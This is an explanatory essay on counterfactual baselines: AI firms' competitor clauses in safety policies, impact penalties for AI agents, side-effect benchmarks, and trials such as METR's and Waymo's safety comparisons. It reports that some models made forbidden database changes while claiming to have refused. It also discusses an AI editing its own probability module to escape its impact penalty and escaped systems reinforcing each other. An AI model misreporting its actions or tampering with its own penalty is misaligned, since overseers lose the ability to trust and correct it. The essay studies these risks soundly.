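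Protections are even harder to judge from outside. A rival may keep some of them secret, and using the model won't necessarily reveal the rest. Different techniques can also work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own protections work, and that the frameworks don't explain how companies would do any of these checks. If a company had an 80% chance of being right about each of the three facts, and its errors were independent, it would be right about all three only 51% of the time.

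The errors probably won't be random, because commercial pressure gives a company a reason to underestimate its rivals' precautions. Suppose two companies start with protections that score 100. They take turns setting their own protections 5% above their estimate of the other's, which is always 20% too low. The first company lowers its protections to 84, the second goes to 71, and the first then goes to 59. Each time, the company making the change believes it is the more careful of the two. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the other developer would not prevent this decline, because keeping the promise depends on the same mistaken estimate. Its promise to share information might prevent it, if the rival used the opportunity to correct the estimate.

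### When matching a rival adds risk

Even with perfect information, a company that lowers its protections to a rival's level may increase the total risk, depending on the kind of harm.

The argument is most plausible for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, a second helpful model may make no difference. But this is true only if terrorists know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions, since an attacker may know only the more famous model, or may lack the equipment and skill to run a downloadable one. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more dangerous together.

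Accidents usually increase with the number of users. Suppose a rival's chatbot gives seriously harmful health advice to 1 in 100,000 of its 10 million users, or 100 people. A larger company has 50 million users, and its better protections keep the rate at 1 in a million, or 50 people. If it lowers its protections to match the rival's, each of its users will face no more risk than the rival's users do. But it will harm 500 people instead of 50, and the total for both companies will rise from 150 to 600.

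The argument is weakest for the risk that people lose control of an AI. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of causing this, two independent ones have almost a 2% chance. The combined risk could be higher, because escaped systems might exchange code or reinforce one another's harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the legal side with a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, each run by a different company. Exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer, and none of the companies protects its workers. Each company can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the worker would have become ill anyway. Four of the five would have had to take precautions to prevent the cancer. Some courts would still hold all five liable.

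A court that reasoned this way would not accept the rival's behaviour as an excuse, even if the company had its facts right. AI developers might be in a worse position than the mines if they had recognised a danger, protected people from it, and then weakened the protection because a competitor did less. They could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues present this as a real possibility for AI companies, not as settled law.

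### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original version had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments, if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent the catastrophe.

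In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause. The other developer no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe. It only had to have passed, or be about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would add only a little risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

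Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still contained the clause and described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to put in place the protections it had planned for the most capable models. The company now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

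According to Williams and Freund (2026) in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new policy changes Anthropic's starting point. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic started with strong future protections and could weaken them if rivals did less. It now starts with more modest ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Its existing protections stayed in place.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to support it on balance. They thought Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway, and that keeping the promise while relying on the exception would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. But they thought a real pause would have been a credible warning, and that a published report admitting unacceptable risk would attract much less attention.

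Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. In the introduction, Anthropic makes the collective-action argument that the danger to society depends on all developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

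An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors. The main commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no rival will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while it has a significant lead |
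| All rivals that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to delay when the race is close and at least one rival lacks strong protections, which is the situation where the collective-action argument applies. It also doesn't commit Anthropic to delay when it can't tell how well protected its rivals are, which it expects to happen often. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to delay in either case. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic determined that it had met the automated-research threshold on the basis of models it expected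 to build, and that it said it was still evaluating the implications.

The policy also regulates how Anthropic may use marginal risk. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, it must publish that comparison, its expected benefits and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe the absolute risk that remains after its protections. These rules make it harder to report that a model adds little risk without mentioning that the total risk is high, though they don't stop Anthropic from going ahead.

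Anthropic uses something close to a pre-AI baseline for one threshold, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's release can't make a model look less dangerous by this test. Anthropic considers rivals only later, when it decides what to do about the danger.

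### "If we hold back, others will proceed"

The argument behind these clauses is much older than AI, and it is persuasive partly because people rarely spell it out. It has five premises:

1. If we hold back, a rival will soon release a comparable model.
2. Our restraint would not persuade the rival to hold back too.
3. Once the rival's model is available, ours adds little risk.
4. The rival's model will be at least as dangerous as ours.
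5. We can reduce the danger from a leading position in ways that we couldn't from behind.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, releasing the model does little harm. Companies often want the stronger conclusion that releasing it makes the world safer, which also requires premises 4 and 5. The earlier points about models used in combination, user numbers and loss of control count against premise 3 for many kinds of risk.

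The risk a new model adds depends partly on how soon a rival would release a similar one. Suppose a model adds one percentage point of risk per year, and a rival would release a similar one three months later. Releasing it now adds about a quarter of a point, and more if the release prompts the rival to hurry. A few months' delay may also matter if people would use the time to prepare defences. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects more broadly to treating the course of AI as fixed, arguing that technology follows money and that regulation can change where the money is.

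The second premise can become true because companies believe it. For example, two companies might each be willing to add up to two percentage points of risk, where the risk is 1% if neither releases its model, 9% if one does and 10% if both do. If each expects the other to release, both will, because each thinks its own model adds only one point. If each expects the other to hold back, neither will release, because doing so would add eight points. The same standards could therefore lead to a risk of either 10% or 1%. The same problem arises with the line of replacement AIs, where each one takes over because it expects the next to do so.

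A company might escape the trap by pausing first. Williams and Freund thought that a pause by Anthropic could prompt others to address the collective problem. A less cautious rival could equally see the pause as a chance to catch up. Responses would probably differ between competitors, so a general statement that "others will proceed" leaves out what most needs evidence, which is how each competitor would respond.

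The best-known version of the premise that a rival would be more dangerous concerns governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, warns that not building the technology could simply put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last and how it would turn into military domination. The answer would also depend on industry, energy and alliances, which a comparison of models leaves out.

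The fullest defence of the last premise, about the value of leading, is Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic grew out of the belief that a careful company could make AI as a whole less dangerous than it would be without that company. This applies the no-deployment baseline to an entire company. Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

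There is some evidence for this kind of influence. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. But companies can also copy weaker commitments, and Williams and Freund worried that others would use version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework as an excuse to weaken their own. No one can observe the AI industry without Anthropic. A fair estimate of the company's effect would have to include how much its success has accelerated its competitors, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

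This is a problem for any company that relies on all five premises. According to Amodei, the race to the top works best for the leader, but the leader is also the company least able to say that someone else would soon release the same thing. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic partly accepts the point in its appendix, where a clear lead is one of the situations in which it commits to delay.

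### Proposals to slow down together

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed changing the conditions the argument depends on. He called for evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, for democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of development together, and for the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

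The legislation Amodei outlined in the November essay included risk assessments, mandatory testing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the plan would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had echoed the call for guardrails.

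Binding rules would mainly affect the first two premises. If every American developer had to meet the same conditions, none could justify a release by pointing to a less careful American rival. In the example of the two companies, each could expect the other to hold back, so both would hold back without becoming any more cautious. A company can therefore argue for a joint slowdown and go ahead in the meantime without contradicting itself, provided it really is working for the slowdown. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic's advocacy fell short of what its own reasoning required.

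American law would not bind Chinese developers, so the argument still applies to them until there is an international agreement. In the meantime, export controls are meant to keep rivals further behind, giving American companies more time to spend on safety. Critics disagree about whether that is enough. Leavy (2026) takes the view stated in the title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, while Karpf objects to the AI industry setting its own pace.

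The proposals would do less for the third premise. If two companies release models under the same rules, the second model can still add accidents, users and new combinations of abilities. Inside evaluators could, however, help a company judge a rival's protections. If a trusted outsider had examined both models and could report which was better protected, the company would no longer have to guess from public documents.

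Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose. One day's share price is weak evidence, and six weeks is a short time, but the delay shows that a leading company can hold back a little without waiting for its rivals, though not that it could withstand a year-long pause.

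Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition concerns absolute risk. If the only test were whether others would proceed, a company could justify continuing no matter how dangerous its models became, as long as a competitor was about to release something equally dangerous.

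## Can an AI work out what the world would be like without it?

A company that wants to know how much risk its model adds can ask outside experts to estimate what the world would be like without the model. An AI with an impact penalty has to make a similar estimate by itself for every plan it considers before it acts.

Suppose an AI has controlled a city's traffic lights for three years. To compare tonight's traffic with a no-deployment baseline, it has to predict the traffic the city would have had with the timers it used before. This requires a causal model, which describes what affects what. The AI's records show that Elm Street is quiet on Friday evenings, but they may not show why. If few people drive there, the street would be quiet without the AI too, but if the AI is holding cars back at the previous junction, the street would be jammed without it.

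The AI also has to remove itself from the model. The standard tool for this is a structural causal model. Richens and colleagues explain that each variable in such a model is a function of its direct causes and a noise term for everything the model leaves out. The AI would replace the function for its own control of the lights with one for the old timers. But over three years the bus company has rewritten its timetable, drivers have changed their routes, and the city has let its traffic engineers go. Unless the model also includes these changes as effects of the AI, the baseline will combine the old timers with a city that has adapted to the AI's control.

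Finally, the AI has to predict conditions very different from those in its data. Nearly everything it has observed happened while it was in control, and its records of the city without it get older every year.

### What averages leave open

The city could get better data by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days. But even a perfect experiment reveals only averages, which can't show what would have happened to a particular person.

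In a hypothetical large randomised trial of an AI tutor, 50% of students pass an exam without the tutor and 80% pass with it. Dana used the tutor and failed. To know whether she would have passed without it, we need to know how many students there are of each kind in the table below, but the trial results are consistent with both columns.

| Kind of student | First possibility | Second possibility |
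|---|---|---|
| Passes with or without the tutor | 50% | 30% |
| Passes only with the tutor | 30% | 50% |
| Passes only without the tutor | 0% | 20% |
| Fails with or without the tutor | 20% | 0% |

Dana would have failed anyway in the first column, while in the second the tutor made her fail. A bigger trial of the same kind wouldn't show which column is correct, because each student takes the exam either with the tutor or without it, and nobody sees both results.

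A structural causal model can give an answer because it includes the reasons students pass or fail. The modeller uses what happened to Dana to work out her noise term, which here is the kind of student she is. The modeller removes the tutor, keeps the noise term the same, and recalculates her result. The answer depends on assumptions that the trial could not check. Without a full model, Richens and colleagues can still put an upper limit on the harm. In this example, the tutor could have harmed at most 20% of students, since only 20% fail with it.

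Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty compares the chances of various outcomes with and without the AI, which a good trial can estimate. Counterfactual harm is better at telling good changes from bad ones, but it is harder to calculate because it depends on how many people would have done better without the AI, and estimating that requires extra assumptions.

### Experiments that came with a simulator

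Early experiments with impact penalties mostly avoided these problems. The robots in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds had a perfect simulator of what would happen if they did nothing. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a less predictable test world, but also used a simulator to work out what that world would be like without the agent.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent walks around this grid, adding and removing cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or clearing away red cells. It earns nothing for sparing green patterns, which are often fragile. Some levels have "spawners" that keep producing yellow cells at random. Cells next to the agent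 neither appear nor die, so it can disturb a pattern just by standing beside it. A level with an idle agent can therefore turn out differently from the same level with no agent.

To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley copied the starting board and ran it without the agent for as many steps as the agent had taken. Because two such runs can differ by chance, they sampled 1,000 later states of the untouched board and 1,000 later states of the board the agent had left behind, then worked out how often each square held each type of cell.

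The comparison between the two sets of averages used the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. A cell that has shifted by one square adds a little to the score, while a cell that has appeared or vanished adds a full point. Total variation distance would miss that difference. Because some noise remains, two untouched runs with random cells still differ by about 10% of the average number of those cells.

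The agents could not use this simulation during training because Wainwright and Eckersley thought it was appropriate only for scoring. They instead tried training with a simple penalty that used a starting-state baseline, subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's reward for each cell that differed from the original board. The table shows some of the results, with side effects as a fraction of the maximum possible.

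| Task | Penalty per cell | Share of task completed | Side effects on green cells | Side effects on yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, no spawners | 0 | 48% | 0.35 | – |
| Build patterns, no spawners | 1 | 42% | 0.21 | – |
| Clear red cells, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Clear red cells, with spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |

The penalty reduced the damage on boards without spawners, though the agent did modestly worse at its task. When spawners were present, the penalty raised the disruption of yellow cells from roughly chance level to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new yellow cells to bring the board closer to its starting state. This is the same kind of interference as in the sushi belt example.

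Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents in SafeLife with a better penalty that didn't need a simulator. The penalty was based on attainable utility for a single goal. A neural network learned to compress each view of the board into one number, and the goal was to make that number high. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal from different positions. The penalty for each action was then the difference between the agent's learned estimates of how well it could pursue the goal after that action and after doing nothing for a step.

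The researchers still scored the agents by comparing the final green cells with those on a board that had developed naturally. The results below are relative to an agent trained with the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Clear red cells | About 75% | About the same |
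| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The penalty had its largest advantage over the alternatives in the task with spawners, where an agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned nothing. Learned estimates can therefore replace a simulator in a world with billions of possible states. But the agent only had to estimate the effect of pausing for one step in a game it had practised at length, and the researchers tested it on the same levels it had trained on. When they trained agents on more levels, side effects tended to increase. An AI that has run a city's traffic for three years would need to estimate the effect of a much longer absence, without having practised being absent.

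### A recommender that estimates its own influence

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to estimate an AI's influence from the kind of records a company already has. A recommender system chooses which posts or videos people see. Training it to maximise long-term engagement rewards it for changing people's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

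Their method first trains a neural network to predict each user's next preferences from a history of what the user was shown and chose. The network can then simulate a user's future under a different recommender by predicting a choice, adding it to the history and repeating the process.

The researchers wanted to compare the result with how people's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody has data on such people, so they used a recommender that picks items at random, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". The penalised recommender then maximises

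engagement + a × (engagement judged by initial preferences) + b × (engagement judged by natural preferences)

where a and b are weights. All three terms look at the same choices but value them by different tastes. If a feed has turned a keen gardener into someone who reads only political arguments, those arguments score well by the reader's current tastes and badly by the other two.

The table gives results for two recommenders that trained entirely on the network's simulated users. The first four rows show how they performed with the "true" users, who were also simulated but followed rules that the network had to learn. The last row is the network's estimate of the total.

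| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement by current preferences | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Engagement by initial preferences | −1.2 | 5.6 |
| Engagement by natural preferences | −1.8 | 4.4 |
| Total | 3.4 | 15.5 |
| Total as estimated by the network | 7.2 | 15.2 |

The penalty reduced engagement somewhat but kept users much closer to their natural preferences. The network also ranked the two recommenders correctly. Its estimate was nearly right for the recommender that changed users little, but more than twice the true figure for the one that changed them a lot, which is the kind a company most needs to detect.

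Carroll and colleagues designed the test to reward manipulation, and they assumed they knew roughly how users choose between items. They expected real people to be more complicated and to require more data, from a wider range of recommenders. Their baseline also still includes a recommender, one that shows a random feed. Without any feed, someone might phone a friend or go to bed, and a random feed can't show what they would think after a year of doing that.

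### When the AI calculates its own penalty

Other people's reactions are particularly hard to simulate. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators of the board game Diplomacy, in which players compete for territory. An agent used the model's simulation to plan its moves, and the researchers then replayed its orders in a real game engine. When the model didn't have the other players' moves, it overestimated how well the plans would work. Giving the agent more moves to choose from increased the predicted gain but not the actual gain.

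The same thing could happen with an impact penalty, even if the AI's errors are random. Suppose an AI is choosing between ten equally useful plans, all with a true deviation of 0.30, and each of its estimates is wrong by up to 0.10 in either direction. It will pick the plan with the lowest estimate, which will be about 0.22 on average. The more plans it considers, the more it will underestimate the impact of the one it chooses.

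Armstrong and Levinstein worried that an AI might also change the calculation. The AI calculates the penalty with its own probability module, which estimates how likely various futures are. Suppose the module gives a takeover a deviation of 0.30. With a penalty weight of 100, the AI loses 30 points. If the AI edited the module to report zero, the penalty would disappear.

Whether this would benefit the AI depends on how the designers define the penalty. If they define it by the probabilities that the present module would calculate, the plan "edit the module, then take over" still has a deviation of 0.30, because the AI evaluates the plan before making the edit. If they define it as whatever number a particular box outputs, the plan has a deviation of zero. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore wanted an abstract definition of the module, since the AI could physically alter any box. Even then,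 if another part of the AI prepares the module's inputs and the definition doesn't cover that part, the AI could change the inputs instead.

An AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to have low impact too, so it should protect the calculation. This argument did not fully reassure Armstrong and Levinstein. An ordinary utility function depends on the state of the world, but their penalty depends on the AI's own estimates, and they thought an AI would tend to change such a goal if it could. They left the problem for later work. Naiff and Goel assumed that the AI doesn't tamper with its world model, and compared the problem to reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward.

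Designers could have a separate model calculate the penalty. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) uses a separate auditor to measure risks from AI agents in business software. The auditor reconstructs the state of the software, because an action that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous given what happened earlier. The researchers checked its judgments against those of other language models and people, but couldn't rule out biases that language models share. An agent may find it harder to tamper with a separate auditor, but the auditor could still miss the same side effects as the agent.

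### Does a poor forecaster look harmless?

Like the AI with the untested lake chemical, an AI that can't predict the effects of its actions will have a low measured impact. Armstrong and Levinstein saw this as an advantage, because it helps separate accidents from plans. To take over an industry, an AI has to predict what its actions will do, and the same predictions reveal the plan's impact.

This reply works when the AI needs the harmful change to reach its goal. It works less well when the harm is a by-product, because the AI can carry out its plan without being able to predict the harm. For example, an AI that designs a factory might have an excellent model of production but a poor model of groundwater.

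| | Chance of contaminated water without the factory | Chance with the factory | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competent engineer's forecast | 10% | 80% | 0.7 |
| The AI's forecast | 40% | 50% | 0.1 |

The AI doesn't intend to contaminate the water, so by its own forecast the contamination is mostly an accident. But an engineer could easily have predicted it, and we would call a human designer who made the same mistake negligent. The penalty doesn't distinguish between effects that nobody could foresee and effects that this particular AI failed to foresee.

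Restricting an AI's ability to predict would therefore be a bad way to stop it taking the weather into account. Lindner and colleagues reject that option because an AI can't minimise side effects it can't predict. The designers could instead base the penalty on what a competent forecaster would have expected, but they would need a forecaster that could understand the AI's plans.

### What tests of language-model agents use as a baseline

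Recent tests of side effects use simpler baselines, several of which work only if the agent is the only source of change. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) gave language-model agents 224 tasks in isolated copies of workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar, and recorded the whole database before and after each task. An agent failed if it made any change the task didn't call for.

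This is a starting-state baseline. It works here because nobody else uses the copy, so the database would have stayed as it was without the agent. The starting-state, idle and no-deployment baselines are therefore the same, except for details such as timestamps, which can differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. The researchers set the test to ignore these details. A starting-state baseline would be a poor choice in a busy office, where they would also have to make the test ignore every change a colleague made.

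*Task Success Is Not Enough* also starts each task from a fixed state, but it checks the agent's own changes against the list of permitted ones. This could work in a busy office, since a log can record who made each change. The check doesn't capture the consequences of those changes, such as a customer cancelling an order because of a mistaken email. In the test, the rate of unauthorised changes was 22.1% for tasks involving linked records, such as recurring meetings or email threads, and 9.4% for tasks where the item stood alone.

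An agent's behaviour can vary even when nothing else changes. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran agents on the same business tasks many times, starting each run with a fresh database, and compared the final database with the original. Across 2,128 runs with nine models, no model damaged the database on every run of any task. The most capable model caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, ten runs in a row would all finish without damage about 18% of the time, so a single run without damage is weak evidence of an agent's usual effect.

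Khurdi also found that one family of models sometimes made a forbidden change but wrote that it had refused. Comparing the databases revealed the change, whereas a grader reading only the agent's messages would have marked those runs as safe.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) comes closer to a counterfactual comparison. It points out that ordinary records show what an agent did but not what its other options would have led to, so the researchers saved the environment at a decision point and ran each available action from there. This resembles a stepwise baseline with several alternatives instead of just inaction. They used the results to train a system that predicts success, cost and serious errors. They also showed that running each action only once can give the wrong ranking, because chance affects the outcomes.

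*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests whether an agent can reason about leaving something undone. In its 60 small worlds, reading a record can permanently rule out a change that the agent needs to make later. The agent has to compare what happens if it reads the record with what happens if it doesn't, and an exact solver provides the right answer. In some worlds the agent should leave the record unread, in others it must read it, and in others reading is worthwhile despite what it rules out.

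| Test | World used for comparison | How the researchers obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pysklo and colleagues | The database at the start | A snapshot of an isolated copy |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | The starting state plus permitted changes | A written list for each task |
| Khurdi | The database at the start of each run | A fresh copy for every run |
| *Agents' Last Doubt* | The results of other available actions | Reruns from a saved state |
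| *Seen Is Set in Stone* | The world if the agent doesn't read a record | An exact solver |

The first three tests use databases in which no colleague would have done the work if the agent had been absent. They can show whether the agent changed a ticket it shouldn't have, but not whether an employee would have handled the whole request better.

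## Measuring what a deployed system changed

The most direct way to find out how people would have managed without an AI is to withhold it from some of them at random. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike in everything else, so the group without the AI shows what would have happened, on average, to the group with it. But researchers must find people who will go without AI for the whole study and make sure they do. Where researchers can't arrange this, they look for a comparison group that already exists, or ask experts to estimate what such a group would have done.

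### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little experience worked alone on a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. For the internet-only group, they blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results.

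Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance, but with so few people finishing, the trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. The results are consistent with AI users finishing anywhere from a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often.

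The people with AI tended to get further before they stopped. After seeing how few had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. This suggests a modest benefit, but it is weaker evidence than a clear result on the outcome they had chosen in advance would have been.

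Four people in the control group admitted they had occasionally used AI anyway. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions, but more cheating would have. Suppose an AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, and half the control group secretly uses it. The control group's rate will be 15%, and the trial will show only half the real effect.

The result also applies to a particular kind of user and a particular generation of AI. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better tools or more practised users could make a bigger difference.

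### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found it increasingly hard to maintain a condition in which people work without AI. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. As Fortune reported, the programmers expected AI to make them faster, but it slowed them down.

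METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The table shows how much AI changed the time a task took.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers the newer figures unreliable, mainly because more programmers were refusing to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed to the refusals. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

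Suppose a programmer has one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it, and eight others that take five hours each either way. All nine would take 60 hours without AI and 42 with it, a saving of 30%. If the programmer submits only the eight five-hour tasks, the trial will show that AI saves no time.

Some participants also left tasks unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the hardest tasks, the ones they complete will make working without AI look faster than it is. Recording hours accurately was also difficult, because programmers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

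METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much time AI saves. But they may also be biased in the other direction. One programmer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People who have lost the habit of programming unaided may now be slower than if AI tools had never existed. In that case the trial measures the effect of taking AI away, which can be larger than the benefit of introducing it, as in the hospital where nurses had forgotten how to check prescriptions.

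One of METR's alternatives is to assign each person to work with or without AI for the whole study. Participants would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Shorter and better-paid trials might persuade more of them to take part. METR could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, though these might not resemble the work programmers would choose.

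### Driverless cars and the people driving around them

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with human drivers in the same places. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, regardless of who was at fault, and estimated that human drivers would have had 3.77. The difference is 82%, or 841 crashes over the whole distance.

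It calculates the human rate in three steps:

1. It divides the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported injury crashes by the miles people drive, using local data and leaving out freeways.
2. It raises this rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. On that basis, 68 recorded crashes represent 100 real ones.
3. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most.

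The third step can reverse the conclusion. Imagine a city where human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 1 in the suburbs. They do 20% of their driving in the centre, so their average rate is 2. A taxi company does 80% of its driving there, so the comparable human rate is 5. If the company's cars crash at a rate of 3, they crash 50% more often than the city's average driver but 40% less often than people driving in the same areas.

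The result could still be biased. The correction for unreported crashes is a national figure, and reporting may vary between cities. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at those hours than people do, the human rate is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

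The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They belong in an estimate of what Waymo changed, since such people do drive. But a comparison with that average doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. It also doesn't show how they compare with the taxi and ride-hailing drivers their passengers might otherwise have used, because Waymo found no suitable public data on those drivers.

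In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers. To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, they removed similar crashes from the driverless total rather than adding crashes to the human total. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and excluded the 78% that they thought a reasonable person would not have reported to the police.

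Their study covered about 50 million Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. It found 68% fewer reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The second figure is almost the same as Waymo's, but the underlying rates differ greatly. These are the San Francisco rates, in injury crashes per million miles.

| Study | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
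| Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |

One human rate is more than five times the other. Correcting the lower rate for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave most weight to the streets its cars use. Both studies found a large reduction, but the number of crashes prevented in San Francisco depends heavily on which human rate is right.

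Some of the reduction in injuries comes from Waymo cars driving empty, not from better driving. In 31 of the 64 reportable Waymo crashes in the independent study, nobody was in the Waymo car, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one person inside who could be hurt.

Waymo's figure of 841 also assumes that human drivers would have driven all 271.3 million miles. Without Waymo, some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and nobody would have driven the miles that its taxis cover while empty. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the overall benefit.

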